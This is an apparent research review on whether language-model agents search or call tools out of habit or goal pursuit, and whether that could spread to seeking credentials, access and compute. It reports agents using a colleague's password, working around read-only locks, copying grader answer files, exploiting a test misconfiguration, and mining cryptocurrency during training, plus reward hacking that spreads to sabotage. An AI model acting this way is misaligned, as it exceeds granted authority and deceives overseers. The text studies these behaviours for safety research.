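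All three models that Ye and colleagues trained this way kept calling tools. Users can choose a high-effort or low-effort setting, and training penalises calls more heavily at low effort. At high effort, the 9B model succeeded on 43.8% of the GAIA tasks with 4.44 calls per task, compared with 40.2% and 8.26 calls before training.

At low effort, the model's success rate on GAIA was about the same as before training, with an average of 3.42 calls. More than half of the removed calls came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the limit of 20, and almost all such attempts had ended in a wrong answer. The model had largely learned to stop when it was making no progress. But a judge model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions require only two linked facts and there are few unnecessary calls to remove, the low-effort setting reduced accuracy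 from 75.8% to 63.2%.

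## Habit, misjudged knowledge or pursuit of a goal

A reward can make a model search more without determining why it searches. Three explanations could account for the same unnecessary search:

- **Free calls:** the model pursues a correct answer, knows roughly how likely it is to be right, and treats searching as free. It searches whenever this might improve its odds, however slightly.
- **Misjudged knowledge:** the model pursues a correct answer but underrates what it knows or overrates the tool, so it expects a search to help more than it does.
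- **Habit:** the model searches because training reinforced searching in similar situations, whatever the search is now worth.

The search is an instrumental subgoal if the model searches for the sake of the answer. This is the case when it searches because calls are free or because it misjudges what it knows, but not when it searches out of habit. "Pursues" here means that the model's searching changes when the usefulness of searching changes, and it needn't imply anything about the model's inner life. Different explanations may fit the same model on different tasks.

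### Making the result worthless

Psychologists had the same problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because pressing has become automatic. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these possibilities with a method called outcome devaluation. After the rats had learned to press, the researchers made the food worthless to them, for instance by pairing it with illness. They then gave the rats the lever again but no food, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing. A rat that presses to get the food should press less straight away, while one that presses out of habit should carry on.

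In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan described the difference as one between two ways of computing an action's value. An animal can predict the action's outcome and judge what that outcome is worth now, or it can rely on a stored value built up from past rewards. If the food goes bad, the stored value stays high until the animal acts and gets a worse reward than expected. A language model's weights don't normally change while it answers, so a pure habit would not wear off this way, and the model could stop only by responding to something in its context.

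Researchers can make a search worthless, or less worthwhile, in several ways.

| Change | Free calls | Misjudged knowledge | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announce a price per search | Searches that add little stop | Searches fall, but too many remain on questions the model knows | Little change, or a similar cut on every question |
| State that the search tool is broken | Searching stops | Searching stops | Searching continues |
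| Supply the answer and vouch for it | Searching stops | Searching stops | Searching continues |
| Ask something unanswerable | No search, if the model recognises the problem | Searching continues if the model overrates what the tool can find | Searching continues |
| Tell the model its true chance of being right, with a price in force | Little change | Unneeded searches stop | Little change |

Telling a model that its search tool is broken is the clearest test of habit, provided the model believes it, because no search can then help. Giving the model the answer is a less clear test, because the answer might be wrong and one check could be reasonable. The wording also matters, because a model told not to search may stop simply to follow instructions, and that would be weak evidence about why it searched before.

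### Putting a price on a search

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested how the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B responds to a price. It answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could run one search on each. A correct answer from memory earned 1, and a correct answer after a search earned only a fraction γ, which varied between 0.1 and 0.65 and which the prompt stated. The best policy is to search if

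γ × P(correct | search) ≥ P(correct | memory)

The model was right 57.8% of the time when it always searched and 22.6% when it never did. Under the mildest penalty for searching, a search was worth 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38 on average, so the model should have searched unless it had more than a 38% chance of being right from memory. Under the steepest penalty, that threshold fell to 6%.

With thinking off, the model searched on 97.7% of the questions and hardly responded to the price. With thinking on, it searched on 61.4% but still adapted only weakly to the price. It sometimes mentioned the price in its reasoning without using it to decide. Instead, it tended to answer if it came up with a plausible candidate and to search otherwise.

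Ding and colleagues then gave the thinking model an estimate of its chance of being right from memory. It searched about as often overall as before, on 65.3% of questions, but much more when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high. The average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, which could be due to chance, so the changed response to the penalty is the better evidence.

The model greatly overrated its knowledge, which should have made it search less. To produce the estimates, the researchers had asked the model how confident it was and corrected its replies using past results. Before correction, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 points on average. The model was right 23% of the time, so underrating itself could have produced a gap of at most 23 points. Because it still searched almost every time, at every price, its behavior fits habit much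 better than a misjudgment caused by self-doubt.

The thinking model can judge whether information is worth a smaller reward when it has the relevant numbers. In a simpler game, one of three boxes held a prize, and the model could guess at once or check boxes first, with each check shrinking the prize. If the likeliest box has a 60% chance, the model should guess immediately if a check halves the prize, but check first if it removes only a fifth. Given the probabilities, the thinking model followed the best policy in 94% of games, compared with 20% when its thinking was off.

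In a third task, the model had to write code to read a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code and see whether it worked. Each step reduced the reward. Even after reinforcement learning with this reward, the model always ran a test before its first attempt, regardless of how much a test reduced the reward compared with running the code. Ding and colleagues describe this as collapse to a fixed policy. It may also have been a sensible response to ignorance. The format had 12 possible combinations, so a blind guess would succeed one time in 12, whereas a model that had learned to read clues in the file names could have guessed right about 30% of the time. When the researchers supplied probabilities based on those clues, the model sometimes ran its code first, even without further training, which suggests that testing first was not a rigid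 habit.

Telling models only that tools are expensive has cruder effects than giving them precise prices. Sun, Liu and colleagues told six models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. For each call per task that Qwen3-4B cut, its accuracy fell by 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, so it was giving up calls that it needed. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy when it cut its calls by 0.51 per easy task, from about two, and by 0.34 per hard task. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing, as one would expect if they already judged their calls necessary or weren't judging this at all.

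### Whether calls follow knowledge

Zeng and colleagues argue that misjudged knowledge, which they call an epistemic illusion, explains the tool calls. They grouped a mixed set of grade-school and competition problems by each model's average accuracy over 1,024 attempts without tools, then had the models attempt each problem eight more times with a code interpreter. The models did not call the interpreter less on problems they solved more reliably without it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, more than it averaged on problems it rarely solved.

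Free tool calls can't easily explain this, because using tools on the best-known problems tended to lower accuracy. But the result doesn't establish that the models underrated themselves, because the researchers measured accuracy and not confidence. A model that consistently underrated its accuracy by 20 percentage points would still be more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, so it should still call tools less often on problems it knows better. A flat call rate requires either confidence that is almost unrelated to accuracy or, as we would expect if the calls were habitual, calls that are almost unrelated to confidence.

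Another, more benign explanation for the flat line at its lower end is that code can't help a model that has no idea how to approach a competition problem, so there is no reason for calls to peak where knowledge is lowest. The number of calls also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In the paper's earlier test, Qwen3-8B made only 0.56 calls per easy grade-school problem.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to align the models' calls with their knowledge. They took many attempts at grade-school problems and paired correct answers to the same problem, one with at most one call and the other with far more. They trained two models to prefer the answer with fewer calls. Across the mixed set, calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, which its developers had trained to reason with code. The table shows the results on each test.

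| Model and test | Calls per problem | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2.2 → 1.6 | 86.1% → 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 1.9 → 1.4 | 43.3% → 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 1.2 → 1.5 | 26.7% → 33.3% |
| ReTool-32B, GSM8K | 2.5 → 0.5 | 87.3% → 94.2% |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 3.1 → 1.2 | 50.0% → 53.3% |
| ReTool-32B, AIME 2025 | 3.1 → 2.5 | 36.7% → 43.3% |

ReTool-32B's calls fell by 80% on the grade-school problems and by 40% on the two competition sets together. Better self-knowledge would produce a larger fall on the grade-school problems, because the model needs tools least on easy problems. Weakening a habit would do the same, because all the training pairs came from grade-school problems. Like a penalty on calls, this training should reduce them whatever their cause. The rise in accuracy is more informative, because if ReTool-32B had been making calls only when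 they improved its odds, removing most of them should have lowered its accuracy.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Sun, Liu and colleagues showed that classifiers can predict from a model's activations whether it needs a tool. They then began the model's response with a sentence committing it to use a tool if the classifier predicted a need, and to solve the task directly if not. This cut tool calls by 38% with an accuracy loss of 1.7%. The best prompt with similar accuracy cut them by only 4.2%. On a set of realistic search tasks, the method removed up to 56% of calls without hurting accuracy.

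Cheng and colleagues looked for where such information gets lost. They trained one classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Late in the network, just before the answer begins, the two classifiers relied on nearly perpendicular directions, meaning that the signal for need had little bearing on the signal for action. They traced most mismatches between need and tool use to the step from recognition to action, and call this a knowing-doing gap.

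If the gap is real, it is evidence against misjudged knowledge as the explanation, because the model would have recognised that it could answer and called the tool anyway, or recognised that it couldn't and answered anyway. But the method favours this conclusion, because the researchers trained the "recognition" classifier on the correct labels. Suppose the classifier is right about need on 85 of every 100 questions, while the model's tool use matches need on only 60. At most 15 of the 40 mismatches can then count as failures of recognition, and at least 25 must count as failures to act, even if the model never uses the information the classifier reads. The classifier may be picking up simple features, such as the length of the numbers, that predict failure without amounting to a judgment by the model. The classifier was also less successful on factual questions than on arithmetic, so the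 case for a gap is weaker for search than for calculation.

### Remedies and budgets

Unanswerable questions come close to a devaluation test, since no search can supply the answer. Xie and colleagues tried four ways to stop models from searching on such questions and then answering anyway. Three changed the prompt by telling the model it could decline, showing it examples of declining, or having it first assess whether the question had an answer. The fourth added ten artificial documents per question to the search collection, each indicating that the question couldn't be answered. These are the averages for six models.

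| Remedy | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right | Tokens Per Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.2% | 71.4% | 733 |
| Permission to decline | 60.2% | 69.9% | 555 |
| Examples of declining | 63.4% | 69.6% | 584 |
| Assessment first | 61.5% | 69.9% | 664 |
| Added documents | 53.8% | 70.9% | 736 |

The prompts raised correct refusals by 11.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the added documents. Xie and colleagues suggest that the documents ranked too low for the models to retrieve them often, or that other pages outweighed them, so the small effect doesn't show that models ignore such evidence. The effect of the prompts suggests that the models partly misunderstood the task. Many seem to have assumed that the user wanted an answer no matter what, and they changed their behavior when told otherwise, as a model pursuing a goal should. Still, the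 models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The researchers measured refusals and computation, not the number of searches, so the remedies may have shortened the models' reasoning more than their searching.

Conversation history also had an effect. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight earlier ones. When the earlier questions were answerable, the model became less likely to decline an unanswerable final question. When they were unanswerable, its refusals held steady or improved slightly. The model may have formed a habit within the conversation, since the final question was no more answerable than before. It may also have reasonably inferred that a user who had asked only answerable questions was asking another.

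The free-calls explanation also predicts that an agent will keep searching on a difficult question while it is unsure of its answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often stop sooner. On a set of very hard research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.9 searches with a limit of 10, 13.8 with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. It got only 12.6% right at the highest limit, and usually stopped because it thought it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

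The researchers then showed the agent its remaining budget after every call. With a limit of 10, the agent made slightly more searches than it had without the display, 8.5 instead of 7.9, and its accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. Their headline figure, a 40.4% reduction in searches, comes from comparing this agent with one that had a limit of 100 and no display. Under the same limit, the display seems to have led the agent to use its searches better rather than make fewer of them. This fits an agent that is pursuing an answer but is bad at judging when it has found one.

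### The key without a door

The closest match to the experiment with rats uses a maze instead of a search engine. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across a grid that it could see in full. In one version, a locked door blocked the route, so the model had to fetch a key, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key.

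The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Overall, 97% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones took it towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data.

Key fetching fell from 100% to 17% once there was nothing to unlock, so it was mostly instrumental, but some attraction to the key remained. The comparison with rats is loose because nobody had trained the model to fetch keys in this maze. A model that has been rewarded for thousands of searches might be much more likely to keep searching when it no longer helps.

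Some wrong moves may also have been sensible given what the model believed. The researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. A faulty reconstruction will make some bad moves look sensible by chance, so the true share is probably lower. Still, judging an action against the agent's own beliefs is the right way to tell a misjudgment from a habit, and researchers could judge searches the same way.

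An exact repeat of a search is a naturally occurring case of devaluation, because the second result usually adds nothing to the first. Ye and colleagues use the term "blind retry" for a call that closely matches an earlier one in its tool, its arguments and what it returns. Some attempts end in a run of three or more near-identical calls, often continuing until the agent reaches the call limit and cannot answer. An agent pursuing a correct answer would stop before that. But the repetition need not be a habit learned from rewards, because language models sometimes repeat a pattern just because it is already in their context.

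### Models that gather too little

Models that value information highly should collect a lot of it when collecting is easy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) tested this with toy blocks. A model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times. The measurements had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, and the model knew that repeating them would help.

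To separate effort from ability, the researchers first tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block. They then estimated how tall a tower it would build if it used that ability fully, and calculated

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score)

If random choices give towers of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67.

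Most models fell short of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then continued without doing so. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they stayed well below what it could have built.

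The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, when some of the models were already about a year old. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The finding is still hard to reconcile with a general drive to acquire information. The researchers also warn that a large number of measurements wouldn't prove motivation, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

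### Which explanation fits which models

The habit explanation fits best for small open models that answer without thinking first and for models trained heavily on one tool. Qwen3-8B without thinking searched at nearly every price, even though it overrated its own knowledge. ReTool-32B kept running code it evidently didn't need and improved when it ran less, but its case is less certain because no one measured its confidence.

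Reasoning models look more like agents that pursue an answer but estimate their chances poorly. Thinking made Qwen3-8B more selective, and accurate probabilities made it respond to prices. Commercial models also adjust to the task. For example, GPT-5.2 ran code 13 times as often on competition problems it found easy as on easy grade-school ones. Reasoning models can overestimate or underestimate their chances, so they search too much on some questions and stop too soon on others.

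The claim that models search too much because they underrate their knowledge is less well supported than its prominence suggests. Zeng and colleagues inferred it from tool calls, while the only direct measure of confidence, from Ding and colleagues, suggested the opposite. The lack of a penalty for searching could still explain many extra searches that help slightly, but not those that make answers worse. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, whose developers may have trained them with penalties for tool calls or limits on their number.

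### Curiosity as a goal in itself

Searching for information could also start as a means to a goal and become a goal itself. Humans may be an example, since people enjoy looking up things they will never use. One suggestion is that curiosity evolved because information helped animals survive and reproduce, long before any of them could work out what a particular fact was good for. An animal that liked finding things out would have done well enough without calculating the value of information.

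Reinforcement learning could similarly lead a model to value searching in itself. If searching nearly always helps during training, a model that searches only to find the answer behaves the same way as one that values searching in itself, so the reward can't favour either. Rewarding a model just for searching, as R1-Searcher did at first, encourages it more directly to value the search. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a drive, just as people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. If a model did come to value information for its own sake, its extra searches would reflect a new final goal and would no longer be evidence of a convergent subgoal.

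Curiosity also predicts different behaviour from habit. A curious model would look for something new, so it would not repeat a query that returns the same passage. It would use up a generous budget and measure a block again if it could learn more. The models in these experiments often did the opposite. A direct test would offer a model that already has its answer two more searches, each with a small penalty. One would repeat an earlier query, and the other would cover an unfamiliar subject unrelated to the task. A model that only wants the answer should decline both, a model with a habit of checking might repeat the query, and a curious model should accept the penalty to search the unfamiliar subject.

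## How a habit of searching could extend to other resources

Over-searching would matter much more if training a model to gather more information also made it seek more permissions, credentials, money or computing power on tasks unlike those it trained on.

The claim that a habit of searching extends to other resources is about the effect of training, so watching a single model can't establish it. Suppose one model learns to search without any penalty for extra searches, and an otherwise identical model learns with a penalty. If each later uses a password that nobody gave it in 5% of runs, there is no transfer, though the 5% may still be worrying. If the rate is 8% for the model trained without the penalty and 3% for the other, the difference in search training accounts for 5 percentage points.

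An agent can also take extra access without transferring a habit from searching, by working out during a task that it lacks something and could get it. This is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, since their agents seek resources because they see what would help. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose between tools with narrow and broad access, all of which could do the job. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 of 544 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 others after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two, because the researchers had made the narrow tools fail temporarily. This looks more like a response to setbacks than a general tendency to seek access, though a habit of escalating after errors would produce the same pattern.

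A loose definition of resource acquisition can also make a habit of searching seem to extend to other resources when it hasn't. A prompt in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes "resource acquisition" as an AI's requests for additional information, data or resources to improve an interaction. By that definition, a model that asks whether the user means Georgia the country or the US state is acquiring a resource, so any increase in clarifying questions would count as an increase in resource-seeking. A test of transfer has to count clarifying questions separately from requests for other resources.

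### Keys and chests

Transfer can begin when a model treats a useful step as a goal in its own right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small game-playing agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key, but nothing for picking up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting.

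The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and explains why training can fail to prevent the mistake. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves much like one that values only chests. The two behave differently in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where the key collector makes long detours that delay its rewards.

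When a model can already answer a question, searching is unnecessary, like collecting spare keys in a maze. But a reward based only on the outcome doesn't penalise unnecessary searches, so even training on these questions may not teach the model that searching is only a means to an answer.

A few training questions on which extra searches lowered the reward might be enough to prevent the habit. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin the agent had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right and mostly ignored coins that the researchers later put elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error.

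The agent in the keys experiment collected too much of something it had already learned to collect, so the result supports only part of the case for transfer. How far a learned preference spreads depends on which feature of the training the model learned to follow. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape.

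A search is a call to a particular tool, a way to get facts, and a way to get something the task lacks, and a model could learn to prefer any of these. A preference for calling the search tool would not extend to other resources. A preference for getting facts might extend to private files, but only a preference for getting whatever a task lacks would also cover permissions and computing power.

Thorstad replies that broadly trained models are less likely to make this kind of mistake. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject, whereas the agent in the maze had only played one game. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, and it answered that hoarding unused keys would be counterproductive.

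The coin experiment supports his view, since more varied training made the agent's goal more accurate. But GPT-OSS-20B is also a broadly trained language model, and it still sometimes fetched the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' maze. Broad training seems to allow a mild tendency to acquire things that are usually useful, though this is much weaker than hoarding.

### When a model learns to cheat

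Training could also change a model's character, so that behaviour learned in one setting affects its conduct in others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) summarises the main evidence, which concerns cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims or behaved like a saboteur in other tests. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that training on low-stakes cheats led to new kinds of cheating and, in some cases, to unrelated harmful behaviour.

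Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on examples, took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was then trained with reinforcement learning. All of their later training differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

This is weak evidence about searching. A model that earns rewards by cheating practises ignoring the purpose of its task, and that habit could plausibly spread. An unnecessary web search normally breaks no rule, so a model could make thousands without practising rule-breaking.

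Ordinary training is a closer comparison. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger first trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written principles, including one against gaming evaluations. They then gave two versions standard reinforcement learning on fixing software bugs, with safeguards that stopped the models from passing by editing the tests. They measured cheating with coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass.

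On one set of these tasks, cheating fell for both models. On another, the cheating rate stayed at 0.5% for one model and rose to 6.4% for the other. When the researchers instead trained the same two models in environments that rewarded cheating, the rates on the second set reached 52% and 13%.

The ordinary training also had side effects. One model's cheating rate rose from 23% to 30% on mostly written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. On a test of honesty under pressure, lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% for one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% for the other. Each model had only one such training run, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The results suggest that training can shift behaviour elsewhere even when it doesn't reward misconduct, but usually by much less than training that rewards cheating.

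Even learned cheating doesn't always spread far to other kinds of task. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the original GPT-OSS-20B for cheating in coding environments, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible coding tasks, but only slightly on the written tasks. Rewarding the models for following their principles in conversation, including the principle against gaming a metric, didn't reduce their cheating on code.

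Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for a more direct effect of training on instrumental behaviour. They tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking or deception. A second model judged whether each response showed such behaviour.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
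| --- | --- |
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| After RLVR | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and a later fall during RLVR, but most of the rise came before RLVR began. The rate then stayed between 34% and 41% until step 450, except for a peak at step 200 that may be noise, since there were only 76 scenarios. The later fall is clearer. A larger model in the same family also ended RLVR with a lower rate (22.4%) than it had after worked examples (35.5%).

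This counts against the idea that training on checkable answers steadily increases a model's tendency to seek resources. The evidence is limited because the models only described what they would do, and the researchers didn't measure how much the models searched. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer before reaching a plan, the cap could have cut off some of what they would have proposed.

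### A credential is both information and access

A habit of gathering information could most easily become a habit of gathering access when the information includes credentials. A password is text that a model can find by searching files, just as it finds a birthplace by searching the web, but a password also lets whoever has it do something new.

A credential gives an agent a new option, whereas ordinary information helps it choose among the options it already has. Suppose an agent has to publish a code change by the evening, and the server rejects its password. It can tell the user, who has a 40% chance of fixing the problem in time, or it can publish with a colleague's password from a nearby file, which is sure to work. If publishing on time is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the colleague's password is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 to the agent.

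An outcome-only reward would count that 0.6 the same as the gain from a useful search, because the calculation has no term for whose password it is. An instruction such as "find what you need" also covers both. The difference is authorization, which a model has to learn. Once it has, publishing under the colleague's name isn't an option unless someone permits it, so the password has no value. The model may still properly come across the file while looking for the cause of the error, and tell the user that it exists.

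*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested almost exactly this case. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one by playing the user and writing the tool results. The agent's own credential failed, and a colleague's valid one was meant to be in a nearby file. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, and in one run it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky and then switched.

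These rates are low, but they understate how often a model would use a credential it had seen, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. For the same reason, we can't tell much from the totals about whether the models hesitated to use it.

A related test with a locked file gives a better idea of what the models had learned. The agent needed to edit a file that the system reported as read-only. The models worked around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, often describing it as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped working around the lock completely, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 runs.

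One written rule would not stop a blind habit of removing obstacles. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro evidently could respect a limit, but they didn't infer one from the lock itself. Kimi K3 is harder to explain this way, since in one run it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. Lim and Neo note that its developer, Moonshot, has speculated that training on long tasks made the model excessively proactive. That is close to a transfer hypothesis, but it concerns long tasks in general rather than searching.

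Models also seem to learn restraint about access separately from other kinds of good behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a tool with more access than necessary rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, that share fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

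Training aimed at access itself worked much better. Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B examples of choosing narrow tools, then penalised it for turning to broad ones too early. Its rate of unnecessary access fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The agent was allowed to use every tool in these scenarios, so the training taught it to be sparing with access, which is related to respecting authorization but isn't the same thing.

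If what a model learns about access is this specific, a model that learns to search too much may not also learn to take passwords. For the same reason, a developer who corrects over-searching can't assume the model will also become careful with credentials.

### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same search tool. Only one copy would lose reward for searching, say 0.05 per search on correct answers. The training would contain no passwords, permissions or budgets. Both copies would then work on tasks unlike the training questions, such as repairing software or organising travel, where extra access is available but nobody has granted it. The agent might find a colleague's password in a folder, a larger machine it could start, or a company card with an unused balance.

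Some of these jobs should be ones in which the extra access wouldn't help. The explanations then predict different results.

| Explanation | Extra access would help | Extra access wouldn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh reasoning only | Both copies take it equally often | Neither copy takes it |
| Learned preference for getting what a task lacks | The copy with free searches takes it more often | Neither copy takes it |
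| Learned habit of collecting things | The copy with free searches takes it more often | The copy with free searches takes it more often |

The researchers would also need to test the original model, because a penalty might make one copy seek fewer resources without free searches having made the other seek more. If the original takes unauthorised access in 4% of runs, the copy with free searches in 9% and the penalised copy in 3%, then free searches account for 5 of the 6 percentage points between the copies. Testing another copy with a penalty on the length of its answers would show whether any penalty on effort has the same effect.

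The penalty could also backfire, because a model that has learned to save calls might be more likely to take unauthorised shortcuts. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to extract records from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two. It listed the folder, found a file meant for the grader that contained the answers, and copied them. The unauthorised route in each job should therefore take as many calls as the honest one, or researchers could mistake a habit of saving calls for a willingness to cheat.

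The agent should also encounter the extra access in every run, which didn't always happen in Lim and Neo's experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 6%, the researchers would need about 750 runs per copy. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since two training runs can differ by chance.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) comes closest. It trained matched versions of a four-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty, but the penalty was for breaking rules, not for searching. In one task, the model completed computing jobs with the help of an outside service, and the instructions limited how much of the service it could use. The model could exceed the limit and finish more work by doing so.

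| | Original model | Rewarded for work only | Rewarded for work, penalised for violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Share of possible work done under the limit's terms | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Attempts that used the extra allowance when permitted | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The reward directly favoured overuse of the service during training, so the rise to 75.0% isn't transfer. It does show that a model may give a stated rule little weight when breaking it earns more reward. In a separate run, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the limit, yet by the end the model broke it and gained from doing so in 97.9% of attempts.

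The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the proposed experiment. When it had permission, the penalised model used more of the service than the original did, so it had learned when use was allowed, not simply to use less. A penalty on searches trains a model only to search less, because it applies equally to searches the user would welcome and searches the user has forbidden.

Shen also found that the effects of training could carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Models trained on resource limits then attempted tasks that required them to publish a finished product while the rules for evidence and approval changed. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained without it. In one run on an outside test, a model rewarded only for work on the resource tasks built a prediction from answer data it was forbidden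 to use, while the original model left the data out. This behavior went from overusing a service to taking forbidden information, the reverse of a searching habit extending to other resources, but a single run can't show that training caused it.

Much of the training needed for a first version of the experiment has already been done. Zeng and colleagues trained mathematics models with and without a penalty on tool calls. These models are close to the pair the experiment needs, although they ran code instead of searching and the penalised versions trained for longer. The published tests cover mathematics, so both versions still need to be tested on a task where the folder contains someone else's password.

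## Agents that took access or compute they were not given

Developers and researchers have recorded many agents taking access or computing power that nobody gave them. None of these developers or researchers compared models trained with and without a penalty on searching, so their records can't show whether search training was the cause. But the records often show whether the extra access helped with the task, which is a good way to tell an instrumental subgoal from a habit or an accident. Most of the benchmarks count any case where the agent took an action or read data that the user's request did not permit, whether or not harm followed.

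### A way around a broken exercise

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published in September 2024, describes an early example. A research version of o1-preview, without the safety training of the released model, had to retrieve a secret text from another machine in a hacking exercise. A bug had stopped that machine from starting. The model scanned the network to find out why it couldn't connect, and found that a misconfiguration let it control the computer hosting the test. It used this access to identify the broken machine and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it started a new copy of the machine that printed the secret.

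OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to the troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also wrote that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

Both descriptions are fair. The access was a means to an end in the strict sense, since the model took it only after the intended route had failed and then used it to get the secret. Nothing in the episode suggests that the model wanted access for other purposes. The scan began as a sensible search for the cause of a fault, so an agent can gain new access without looking for it.

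### Mining on the training servers

One case is harder to explain as a means to an end. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open model trained with reinforcement learning to do programming and other tasks in isolated environments. During training, the cloud provider's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

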